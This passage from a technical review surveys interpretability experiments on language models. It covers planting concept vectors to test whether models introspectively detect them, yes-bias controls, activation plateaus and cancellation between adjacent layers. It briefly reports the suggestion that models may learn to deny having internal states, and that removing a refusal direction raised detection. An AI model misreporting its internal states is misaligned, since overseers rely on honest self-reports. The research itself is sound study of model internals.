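
Researchers who interpret the results as introspection reply that yes-bias does not explain the results in larger models. Lindsey found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions in Opus 4.1. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main test, responses to questions with an obvious answer shifted by less than 0.2 points. Such questions are a lenient control, however, because a moderate push towards "yes" will not overturn a very confident "no". Responses to questions on which the model was already unreliable, such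 as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. The largest shift on the detection question was greater, at 39.1 points, but with several prompts, responses to the unreliable questions shifted more than responses to the detection question.

Lederman and Mahowald designed controls that resemble the detection question more closely. When they planted a vector at layer 30 with high strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At many layers it also reported injections into another model as often as into itself, though it had no evidence about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald initially took the layers where these rates differed as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state, but withdrew that reading after finding that longer prompts about Qwen itself also lowered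 its reports. At layer 30 detection was still more common than any of the false claims, so some sensitivity to the planting remains, but much less than one would infer from the raw detection rate.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct answer to the yes-bias account in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. If detection only meant that a vector had pushed the model along a single "yes" direction, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected well and planted the difference between the two vectors, and also its opposite. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs. They acknowledge that a single direction explains a substantial part of the differences between concepts, but it cannot explain all of them.

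### Information that the answer leaves out

A planted message can be present in a model's late layers and still be missing from its answer. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, when the model had no explanatory document, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without a planted concept and 0.3% with one. When it had a document about earlier states, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%. A greater readiness to say yes would have raised both figures, so the document must have helped the model use the planted information. But on Llama 3.3 70B, the document raised false positives to 97%.

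Intermediate layers show the signal more clearly than the output does. When a concept was planted, the logit lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% around layers 58–62, but this fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that models may learn to deny having internal states. Macar and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. In Gemma 3 27B, removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

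Training also affects whether a model can correctly report if a vector was added. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. An OLMo 3.1 32B model learned to tell the two cases apart only when its developers trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. But the related base model in Rubin and colleagues' study could already locate an altered sentence 89.6% of the time, so a model evidently doesn't need to be able to report that a vector is present to report where it is.

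Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced these two parts of the answer to different attention heads. They planted a concept vector at one of ten tokens, or at none of them, and had the model answer with a position or "none". In each of three models, a set of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model named a position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. They then replaced the middle heads' outputs with those from a run with the vector at one position, and the later heads' outputs with those from a run with the vector at a different position. The models named the position used in the later heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position used in the middle heads' run in 3–5%.

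Resetting the middle heads to their undisturbed outputs made the model answer "none" more often, even when the later heads still supplied the location. An experimenter who saw only that answer would count the location as lost even though it had reached a late layer.

### Why probes find random vectors that models do not report

Random vectors produce the largest disagreement between probes and self-reports. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same length. Averaged over 16 prompts, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 points and noise raised it by 0.24. One prompt was an exception, with noise raising it by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1. Yet Rubin and colleagues' probe located random vectors almost as well as concept vectors, with accuracies of 80.2% and 86.1% when the vectors were planted at layer 6. OLMo's own answers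 were also well above chance, at 32.6% for random vectors and 42.8% for concept vectors.

Part of the disagreement comes from the answer format. OLMo had to choose one of nine sentences, so even a faint trace could change its choice. In Zou and colleagues' test, a model could answer "none", so a faint trace had to outweigh that option. "None" counted as wrong whenever a vector had been planted. They ran 180,000 trials per model, planting random directions at every position in every prompt. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

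| Model | Concept vectors located | Random vectors located | Random trials where the model named any position | Share of those positions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 0.84% | 3.4% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 6.71% | 24.9% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 0.00% | 4.6% | 0% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to concept directions rather than to any disturbance. Random vectors did not trigger detection, since the models named a position about as often as they did with nothing planted, or less often. But the positions they named did depend on where the vector was planted. The vector was planted equally often at all ten positions, so unrelated answers would have been right 10% of the time. Qwen and Llama were right more than 20% of the time. Gemma was almost never right in over 8,000 attempts, which is also far from chance and resembles the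 result for the linear model's decoder when it points more than 90 degrees away from the signal. This evidence is narrow, because the answers may come mainly from the few prompts on which the models name a position even with nothing planted.

Selection also gave the concept vectors an advantage. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts and kept the 300 words that the models located most accurately, but they used random directions without selecting among them. The models would have located an average word less accurately.

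The geometry of large spaces may explain much of the remaining difference. In OLMo's 5,120 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with any given direction. If a "yes" depends on units that respond to particular directions, a concept vector with a cosine of 0.5 to one of those directions changes the unit's input about 50 times as much as a random vector of the same length. Normalisation shrinks the sentence's own content by about the same amount for both kinds of vector. A trained probe can learn to use that shrinkage, but the model's "yes" may not depend on it. Probes and models would then disagree because they respond to different effects of the same added vector. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, but only at four times the length that worked well for concept vectors, which is consistent with this explanation.

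### Strong vectors and damaged text

Many of these experiments use vectors longer than the states they change. Zou and colleagues used strengths of 3 to 6 relative to the original vector. At such strengths, a model might find the altered position because it can no longer read the text there. To test whether an odd word is enough to reveal the position, they left the activations alone and replaced one of the ten words with the concept word. The models then named that position in at most about 11% of trials, which suggests that an odd word is not enough. This control does not test whether a word the model cannot read would be.

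According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Singh and colleagues also object that models cannot reliably distinguish altered activations from matching changes to their input. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that changing the input also changes the internal states, so a model may have access to the change and be confused only about its source.

The strength of the added vector also affects which answers are counted. At high strengths, Lindsey saw models become absorbed in the concept or write garbled text. Lederman and Mahowald compute detection rates from coherent answers only, and they include strengths at which as few as 5% of answers are coherent at some layers. If only 5% are coherent, a detection rate of 50% would mean coherent detections in 2.5% of all trials. Differences in detection rates between layers or directions therefore partly reflect how much each added vector disrupts the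 model's writing.

### How a planted direction turns on its way

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report planted concepts, and measured how the models reached their answers as well as whether the answers were correct. The best model detected 95.5% of planted vectors for concepts absent from its training and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false positives on inputs without a planted vector.

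In Gemma 2 9B, they then planted vectors of equal length computed in other ways. Detection was 89–96% for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 or more to the training method's vectors, 64% at a cosine of 0.70, 1–9% below 0.3, and 0% for random directions. The 0% is partly due to training, since an eighth of the training examples contained random noise that the models were evidently meant to reject. The failures below 0.3 are better evidence that the detector depends on direction.

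Rivera and Africa also followed the planted vectors from layer 28 to layer 41, the last layer. They averaged the changes at layer 41 over many concepts to get a shared direction. For new concepts, the cosine between the change and this direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41. Over half of the change's squared length at layer 41 therefore lay along the shared direction, which makes an injection easier to detect but doesn't help identify the concept.

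Rivera and Africa fitted a matrix and a constant vector on 140 concepts to predict how an added vector changes the last layer. On new concepts, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.44 when the prediction was just the original vector rescaled. They take this gap as evidence that the layers rotate the vector. But predicting the same average change for every concept would score about 0.75, so most of the improvement may come from the constant. Only the smaller gain from 0.75 to 0.85 is evidence that the layers transform individual concepts' vectors predictably.

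They then skipped the layers in between and added the predicted change directly at layer 41. The probability of a detection report was 0.503, compared with 0.502 when the vector passed through those layers as usual. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, about the same as adding random noise and lower than adding nothing. By the last layer, the message that the model reads no longer points along its carrier direction.

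## How the response depends on the direction and size of a disturbance

In the linear model, doubling the strength of a planted change doubles its effect at the reading site. In a language model, however, a small change to a state that ordinary text produces hardly affects the activations in later layers, while a somewhat larger change in the same direction can alter them completely. The region around such a state where changes have little effect is called an activation plateau. The outcome of a recovery test can therefore depend on whether the planted changes are large enough to move the state off the plateau.

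### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested how far a vector inside GPT-2 Small can move before the output changes. At an early layer, they rotated the last token's vector towards random directions while keeping its length constant. The next-token predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial vector, drawn at random with the mean and covariance of real ones, the predictions began to change immediately.

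*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model's output changes as its internal state moves in a straight line from one prompt's state to another's. If the prompts called for different continuations, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. If the prompts differed only in a near-synonym, the output changed at an almost constant rate, which suggests that both states lay in the same stable region. The output of networks with random weights also changed at an almost constant rate, and the jumps became sharper with training and with model size. A random-weights baseline may therefore differ from a trained model both in its recovery rate and in how that rate grows with the strength of the disturbance.

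*Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Holding the attention layers' outputs fixed during the move between two states had little effect, but holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely. Each additional layer between the planting and reading sites made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. The MLP blocks' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and much larger at the boundary.

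A Jacobian computed at a real state therefore describes the plateau but not where it ends. If a network responds to a change x with x³, its Jacobian at zero is 0, so a linear analysis predicts no response. A change of 0.1 produces a response of only 0.001, but a change of 1 produces a response of 1. Strong planting would make the gain for small changes look too high here, whereas it made that gain look too low in the earlier tanh example.

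### The dispute over random directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the predictions changed sooner when they pushed a state towards another real state than towards a random one. They reasoned that two real states differ in a limited number of features, so the push would be concentrated on those features and take them past a threshold sooner.

In the first report, the real and random directions were both computed by subtracting the original state from a target state, so moving along either one also removed part of the original state. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that this subtraction made the baseline unfair. They replaced both kinds of direction with differences between two states unrelated to the original. The new directions changed the predictions less, and the gap between real and random directions nearly vanished. Heimersheim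 then added a note to the first report saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions, since the baseline might explain much of the difference. He did not withdraw the finding that plateaus exist.

The subtraction does not obviously explain all the original evidence. Heimersheim and Mendel had also found the gap when they rotated states at constant length. Adding a multiple of the original state to a direction does not change that rotation. Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight-line additions.

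Their results also show that random directions drawn uniformly from the whole space had less effect than random directions with the covariance of real states. So when a model responds more to concept vectors than to uniformly random ones, as in the introspection experiments, part of the difference may come from this covariance rather than from the concepts.

### Finding the edge of a plateau

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared directions with mixtures of those same directions, not with random ones. Under the superposition hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders, feature directions must overlap, so each active feature produces small false signals along others. Hänni and colleagues had argued in 2024 that a network computing with such features must suppress the false signals and let the real ones through. Ferreira da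 Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction. If networks do this, a disturbance along one feature should get through more easily than an equally large one spread over several.

To test this, they rotated a state h through an angle θ towards a unit vector d perpendicular to it:

h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · |h| · d.

The disturbance changes the state's direction but not its length. The researchers applied it at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, although Janiak and colleagues had mentioned Gemma as an exception to the usual pattern of stable regions. The researchers then measured how far the state moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance exceeds a threshold.

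For two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, they also rotated the state towards mixtures,

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂,

with φ between 0 and 90 degrees. The threshold for each pair was half the largest distance reached along the less responsive of the two directions. They had first tried one threshold for all pairs, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once.

They assume that the response depends on

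w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the change along d₁ and d₂, and the weights w₁ and w₂ describe the network's sensitivity to each. The plateau breaks when this sum reaches a fixed value. A rotation through θ gives x₁ = |h| sin θ cos φ and x₂ = |h| sin θ sin φ. If the plateau breaks at θ₁ along d₁ alone and at θ₂ along d₂ alone, those two measurements determine the weights, and the condition for a mixture becomes

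(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim estimated p by fitting this curve to the measured angles.

### Why the exponent matters

Suppose that the network is equally sensitive to both directions, so that θ₁ = θ₂, and take an even mixture, where cos φ = sin φ = 1/√2. The condition simplifies to

sin θ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin θ₁.

For p = 2, the factor is 1, and the mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. For p = 2.3, the factor is 1.046, so if each direction alone breaks the plateau at 40 degrees, the mixture breaks it at 42.3 degrees. As p grows, the factor approaches 1.41, because only the larger component matters in the limit.

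The directions may also differ in sensitivity. Take a change of length 1 along d₁ and tilt it towards d₂ by φ. For p = 2, the sum that determines the response is

w₁ cos² φ + w₂ sin² φ = w₁ + (w₂ − w₁) sin² φ.

When p = 2, the response is the same for every mixture of two directions if they have equal weights. If the weights differ, the response rises steadily from the less sensitive direction to the more sensitive one, so it is smaller along the less sensitive direction than along any mixture. This holds for any pair, so p = 2 cannot make every feature direction stand out from its mixtures.

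For p above 2 and a small tilt φ, measured in radians, the sum is approximately

w₁(1 − pφ²/2) + w₂φᵖ.

The tilt lowers the response by an amount proportional to φ² and raises it by an amount proportional to φᵖ. The increase is smaller than the decrease when φ is small enough, so each direction is a local peak, even if the other direction is much more sensitive. But the peak can be very narrow at p = 2.3. If w₂ is four times w₁, tilting d₁ by more than about 0.9 degrees raises the response above that of d₁ alone.

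Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also make a counting argument. With p = 2, the response to any number of features reduces to a single matrix, as with the pullback metric. A matrix in d dimensions has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, so it cannot favour all the features that superposition assumes, which number more than d.

### The measured exponents

They fitted p for three types of candidate feature and three types of control. The first type of candidate is a contrastive direction, which is the average difference between states for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second is the direction of one of a sparse autoencoder's most active latents. A method called MELBO finds the third by searching for directions that cause large changes in later layers. The last column of the table, calculated from the median p, shows how much further, measured by sin θ, an even mixture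 must move the state to break the plateau.

| Direction type | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra movement for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.3% |
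| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.3% |

The random differences are the most demanding control because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed them the same way as contrastive directions, but from unrelated texts. Contrastive directions are clearly above this control, though the effect is small. The evidence from MELBO is weaker. Its interval nearly reaches 2, and mixtures may respond less partly because MELBO selects directions for their large response.

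Contrastive directions also gave exponents of about 2.3 in five other models: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all the models, layers, texts, thresholds and measures of response tested. The result for autoencoder latents comes from Gemma alone.

A quadratic response could appear to have these exponents if the later layers turned changes along d₁ and d₂ into changes that slightly oppose each other. A cosine of −0.09 between the two resulting changes would delay the break from the plateau for an even mixture as much as p = 2.3 does. The opposite mixture, d₁ − d₂, would then break the plateau early, whereas under p = 2.3 both mixtures would break it late. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied φ only from 0 to 90 degrees, so they did not test opposite mixtures. Doing so would be a simple way to rule this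 explanation out.

### A toy network with known features

Nobody knows how closely the candidates match a language model's true features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the test on a two-layer network whose features they knew. The network uses only 1,024 neurons to remove noise from between 4,096 and 16,384 features, depending on the version. Pairs of true features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. In the version with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at a disturbance size of 4.1 for one feature, 4.3 for another, and 4.70 for an even mixture of the two. The last value matches the formula's prediction for the fitted exponent of 2.91.

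In the toy network, tilting the directions until their cosine with the true features was about 0.8 lowered the exponent p to between 2.3 and 2.6. The exponent of 2.3 in language models may therefore be too low because the candidate directions are imperfect. In Gemma, rotating contrastive directions towards random ones also lowered p, from about 2.4 to 2. But the toy network suppresses small inputs by design, because its activation function, the cube of tanh, is very flat near zero. Its results show that the method can detect error correction, but they aren't evidence that language models perform it.

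Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could have another cause, such as a general robustness that pulls disturbed states back towards the region where real states lie. In that case, contrastive and control directions would still differ, but the difference would not be evidence of computation in superposition. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

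Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, provide some support for the broader explanation. They moved states along circles of constant length and measured how quickly this changed the state a few layers later. Pairs of real states lay in separate basins, regions where the later state changed slowly, with a region of fast change between them. Pairs of artificial states with the same mean and covariance as the real ones usually shared one basin. This difference did not appear after a single layer.

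### Choosing a strength

Adding a perpendicular vector to a state rotates it by an angle whose tangent is the vector's relative strength, meaning its length divided by the state's. A strength of 0.2 gives 11 degrees, a strength of 1 gives 45, and the strength of 4 that Rubin and colleagues used gives 76. If a model's plateaus end at about 40 degrees, as in GPT-2 Small, a test at 0.2 stays on the plateau while a test at 4 goes far beyond it, so recovery at one of these strengths is weak evidence about recovery at the other.

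Which directions have the largest effect can also change as the disturbance grows. Lee and Heimersheim pushed states in the direction of an autoencoder's reconstruction error, the difference between a state and the autoencoder's copy of it. For autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions, the effect remained small until the push reached a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For ordinary autoencoders, the effect stayed close to that of random directions with realistic covariance. Two real states were typically about 82 apart, so a push of length 50 is within the range of natural differences.

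The distance to the edge also varies between states, as Finlayson and colleagues found when they added a vector to make Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese. On a type of text they had not used for tuning, the best fixed strength produced a Chinese token 74.8% of the time. Setting the strength for each state so that the vector moved it into the neighbouring basin raised this to 77.9%.

A recovery rate measured at a fixed strength can therefore average over states that were moved past the edge of their plateau and states that are still on it. Suppose half the states have plateaus ending at 30 degrees and half at 50, and a decoder reads a planted bit perfectly beyond the edge but guesses at chance on the plateau. Planting at 40 degrees then gives a recovery rate of 75%, the average of 100% for the first half and 50% for the second.

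Very strong planting, by contrast, damages the computation under study. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) looked for a usable range in eight open models. They disturbed a model's activations on one of two sentences and asked it which sentence was disturbed. Some trials used dropout, which sets a random share of activations to zero. The models answered at chance below a minimum dropout rate and began to fail simple comprehension questions above a maximum rate. The usable range was 6–46% for Llama 3.1 8B and 36–86% for Seed-OSS 36B, so only rates between 36% and 46% suit both.

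A decoder that reads the model's own output may do best at an intermediate strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses how adding a vector changes next-token probabilities. It predicts a range of strengths in which the intended tokens become more likely but probability has not yet concentrated on a few of them.

To compare strengths, the other settings must stay fixed. On the untrained OLMo network, Rubin and colleagues' probe scored 30.5% at a strength of 2, read from layer 60, and 37.2% at a strength of 4, read from layer 24. The difference could reflect the change in layer as well as the change in strength.

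### Several bits at once

In the linear model, three measurements determine the response to every mixture of two directions. They don't when p is above 2, and the discrepancy with the linear model grows as more directions are added. Suppose that a change along any one of 16 directions breaks the plateau at size 1, and that the formula for pairs extends to all 16. A change of size b along every direction at once then breaks the plateau when 16bᵖ = 1, which gives b = 0.30 for p = 2.3.

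At a strength of 0.30, a one-bit test would therefore stay on the plateau, while a 16-bit message with the same strength per bit would reach the edge. An experimenter who tested each direction separately might conclude that none of them carries information at this strength. The result reverses if the experimenter holds the total length fixed instead. At a total length of 1.1, the single bit gets past the edge but the 16-bit message does not, because it needs a total length of 1.2 to reach it.

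### Small responses that a decoder can still read

A plateau shrinks a planted change but may not erase it. The later layers might reduce a change of size 1 to 0.1, either by responding weakly or by cancelling most of it. The linear model's formula then gives an accuracy of 54% if the noise at the reading site has a standard deviation of 1, and 97.7% if the standard deviation is 0.05.

Natural differences between states on the same plateau may also shrink by the same factor, which leaves the bit as easy to detect against them as before. Chance-level answers do not establish that a disturbance has no effect on the model, although Fornasiere and colleagues treat disturbances below their minimum that way. Rubin and colleagues' probe could identify the altered sentence almost perfectly when the model's answers were at chance.

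A decoder can recover a bit written as the sign of a change along direction d only if the changes along d and −d move the later state to different places. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how far the later state moved, and their formula gives the same result for both changes. A large response on their measure therefore does not guarantee that a decoder can recover the bit.

The direction from which a concept is easiest to read can also differ from the direction that changes behaviour most. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The range ran from the plain difference between the average states with and without the concept to a version adjusted for how much states vary in each direction, which suits a probe better. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and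 concept, the best directions for changing behaviour were closer to the plain difference than the best directions for reading were.

Sadeghi and Becker scaled the vectors they added to have equal effects on the model's predictions for unrelated text, rather than equal lengths. In a recovery test, this would stop a direction from scoring well only because it disrupts the model more. But it would also compensate for some of the differences in gain that the test is meant to measure.

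The response is larger along contrastive directions than along their mixtures, but it is an open question whether planted bits are also easier to recover along contrastive directions. An experimenter could test this by writing one bit at a time along single directions and along mixtures of both signs, at several angles on either side of the plateau's edge. Each case would need its own trained decoder.

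## Checking recovery against direct measurements of what layers pass on

If a recovery rate measures representation geometry, it should agree with measurements that don't use a message decoder. One such measurement is a layer's Jacobian, which gives the layer's response to a small change in any direction. Another method adds noise wherever a layer reads the residual stream and calculates how distinguishable two states remain. Agreement would be persuasive because the methods have different weaknesses. A recovery test can miss information if its decoder is weak, a Jacobian can be inaccurate for large changes, and the noise method requires retraining the network.

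### How adjacent layers cancel

A planted vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, and layers do remove part of what earlier ones added. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured this in seven families of open models. For every token, they computed the cosine between the vectors that adjacent layers added to the stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, these cosines averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such pattern.

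Chance does not explain cosines of this size. When Patrawala and colleagues compared adjacent layers' contributions on different tokens, the cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033. The cancellation also develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent cancellation after 5% of its training, some after 21%, and more later.

*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) found a smaller effect. The original procedure, run on the same main model, gave an average cosine of −0.123 over the layers where the effect is supposed to appear, and −0.212 for the strongest pairs. Dam and Gopalakrishnan then removed each layer's average contribution and a few dimensions with very large values, because these can dominate a cosine. Five models still had cosines between −0.222 and −0.127, but Mistral 7B and three others had only −0.052 to −0.029. Cancellation is therefore real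 in several models, but its size depends on the method of measurement.

### Does the next layer single out what the last one wrote?

A negative cosine could arise without either layer responding to the other, so Patrawala and colleagues also ran an intervention. Let x be the stream before a layer and a the layer's contribution. They changed the next layer's input from x + a to

x + (1 + α)a,

with α between −1, which removes the contribution, and 1, which doubles it. As α grew, the next layer's output pointed more strongly against a, and the relationship was nearly linear. The next layer therefore does respond to a. When α exceeded 2, the opposition usually began to weaken.

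At α = −1, the cosine often became positive, especially in early layers. Patrawala and colleagues describe this as compensation for the missing contribution. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's analysis suggests a simpler explanation. They removed the previous layer's contribution from the input of the next MLP and split what the next layer writes along that contribution into

A + C − D.

A is what attention writes, and C is what the MLP writes even when the contribution is absent. D, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes when the contribution is present. Adjacent layers cancel when D exceeds A + C. In OLMo 1B, C stayed between 0.120 and 0.175 of the contribution's length throughout training, while D grew from 0.004 to 0.304. Removing the contribution eliminates D but leaves C, which is positive, so the cosine can change sign without any repair mechanism.

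Patrawala and colleagues propose, but do not test, that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer suppresses those that don't fit. If so, the damping should target what the previous layer wrote at the same token. But in all ten gated-MLP models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested, the next MLP damped the previous layer's contribution at the same token less than it damped that layer's contribution at another token.

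A gated MLP multiplies each neuron's input by a gate value, which in these models is slightly negative when the gate is closed. Many neurons write partly along the direction they read, so a neuron that adds to this direction when its gate is open subtracts a little when its gate is closed. At any token, 62–83% of gates are closed, and together these small subtractions shrink most of what the MLP reads. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this explanation by continuing to train Qwen2.5 0.5B while gradually removing the negative gate values. The cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, while the same training with unchanged gates raised it only to −0.170.

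A planted vector should therefore shrink even if the model has no mechanism for rejecting foreign content. Averaged over directions, the next gated MLP cancels 15–46% of a vector's length, although it amplifies a fifth to a third of individual directions. As in the linear model, random carriers would mostly hide this variation between directions.

### Cancelled, reinforced and untouched directions

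To find out which directions a layer cancels, Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian of the layer's own response, without the copy of the change that stays in the stream. Call this matrix R, so that a small change δ becomes δ + Rδ. The layer opposes the change if δᵀRδ is negative. That number depends only on the symmetric part of R,

S = (R + Rᵀ)/2,

whose eigenvectors are perpendicular. If u is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, the layer's response to u has a component λ along u. A value of −1 cancels the original change, 0.5 increases it by half, and 0 leaves its length along u the same.

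In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. For each of 50 cases with cancellation, Patrawala and colleagues took the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous layer's contribution was largest. These directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance. Their eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, compared with 0 in 50 cases without cancellation. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that the next layer corrects some parts of the contribution and reinforces others. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found the same pattern when they used another token's contribution, so the clusters describe how the layer treats different directions but are not evidence that it checks what the previous layer wrote.

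The linear approximation had an error of about 5% for changes of up to a tenth of the previous layer's contribution. That contribution is usually shorter than the stream, so the corresponding planting strength would usually be below 0.1. Patrawala and colleagues checked the error only along the contribution, so an experimenter would need to repeat the check along each carrier direction.

### A planted message in a cancelled direction

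The symmetric part S leaves out some of the layer's response. The rest of R is the matrix K = (R − Rᵀ)/2, and Ku is always perpendicular to u. After the layer, a change along u has become

(1 + λ)u + Ku.

If λ is −1, nothing remains along u, but Ku may still carry the message. In the table's example, Ku has length 0.8, the planted change has length 1, and the reading site has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. As in the linear model, the decoders can subtract the undisturbed state.

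| Direction | λ | Length left along the carrier | Accuracy of a decoder fixed along the carrier | Accuracy of the best decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | −1 | 0 | 50% | 78.8% |
| Untouched | 0 | 1 | 84.1% | 90.0% |
| Reinforced | 0.5 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 95.5% |

For the cancelled direction, a decoder fixed along the carrier fails completely, although the message is often still recoverable. The term "untouched" is also misleading, because an eigenvalue of 0 means only that the layer's response has no component along u. The layer may still respond in other directions.

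*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* provides evidence that the perpendicular part is large in real models. About 98% of the eigenvalues of its averaged Jacobians were complex, whereas symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. This alone is weak evidence, since even a small K can make closely spaced eigenvalues complex. Better evidence comes from comparing the 64 directions a layer responds to most with the 64 it writes in most. Excluding the stream's own copy, their overlap was below about 0.20 at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where a symmetric matrix scores 1 and unrelated directions score 0.016. Layers therefore tend to write in different directions from those they respond to.

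Comparing directions in the wrong coordinates can also hide a connection. Oskin compared what some components of a 12-layer model wrote with what later components read. The correlation was −0.02 when he described the writing component in terms of the output vocabulary and the reading component in its own layer's coordinates, and 0.28 when he described both in the reading layer's coordinates.

### What effective rank leaves out

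*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* multiplies the Jacobians of all of a network's layers to follow a change through the whole network. For Llama 3.1 8B, the product's effective rank, based on squared gains, was 6.7 out of 4,096 dimensions. The paper concludes that only about seven directions survive the passage through Llama. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 at the end of pretraining.

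A low effective rank doesn't establish that a network has lost information. Suppose a network multiplies 7 directions by 1,000 and passes the other 4,089 on at their original length. Its effective rank is 7.1, although it has lost nothing. With little noise at the reading site, a good decoder could recover a message planted along any of the 4,096 directions. A network can therefore have both high recovery and a low effective rank, because effective rank depends on the sizes of the gains relative to one another, while recovery depends on the size of each gain relative to the noise.

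Eigenvalues alone are also a poor guide to what survives. In the same study, removing the part of each Jacobian that its eigenvalues do not determine raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. Two networks whose layers have identical eigenvalues can therefore transmit changes very differently.

### Directions with large and small effects on the output

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) sorts directions by their effect on the rest of the network instead of on a single layer, using a pullback metric based on next-token predictions. When Shafran and Geva added vectors in 64 random directions at 14 strengths, the metric closely predicted how much the model's predictions changed. In four models, the effective number of directions was between 23 and 47, or about 1% of the stream's dimensions. These directions varied with the context. In most of the models, the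 direction that best promoted a concept in one text had a cosine below 0.2 with the best direction for the same concept in another.

Shafran and Geva also trained linear probes to detect 50 concepts. Probes limited to the 128 directions with the largest average effect had a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for unrestricted probes. Most of the information needed to detect these concepts is therefore available in directions that strongly affect the output. It could also be present in other directions, whereas a random message planted along a single low-effect direction would have no duplicate at the planting site.

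In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) divided the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B into 1,536 "live" directions and 768 "quiet" ones, which have less effect on the final layer. Removing the quiet part did not harm simple probes, and sometimes improved them, but it made the model's predictions worse. The loss was 5% of the benefit of having the full activation at layer 12 and 8% at layer 20. The researchers warn that quiet directions may still matter in particular contexts.

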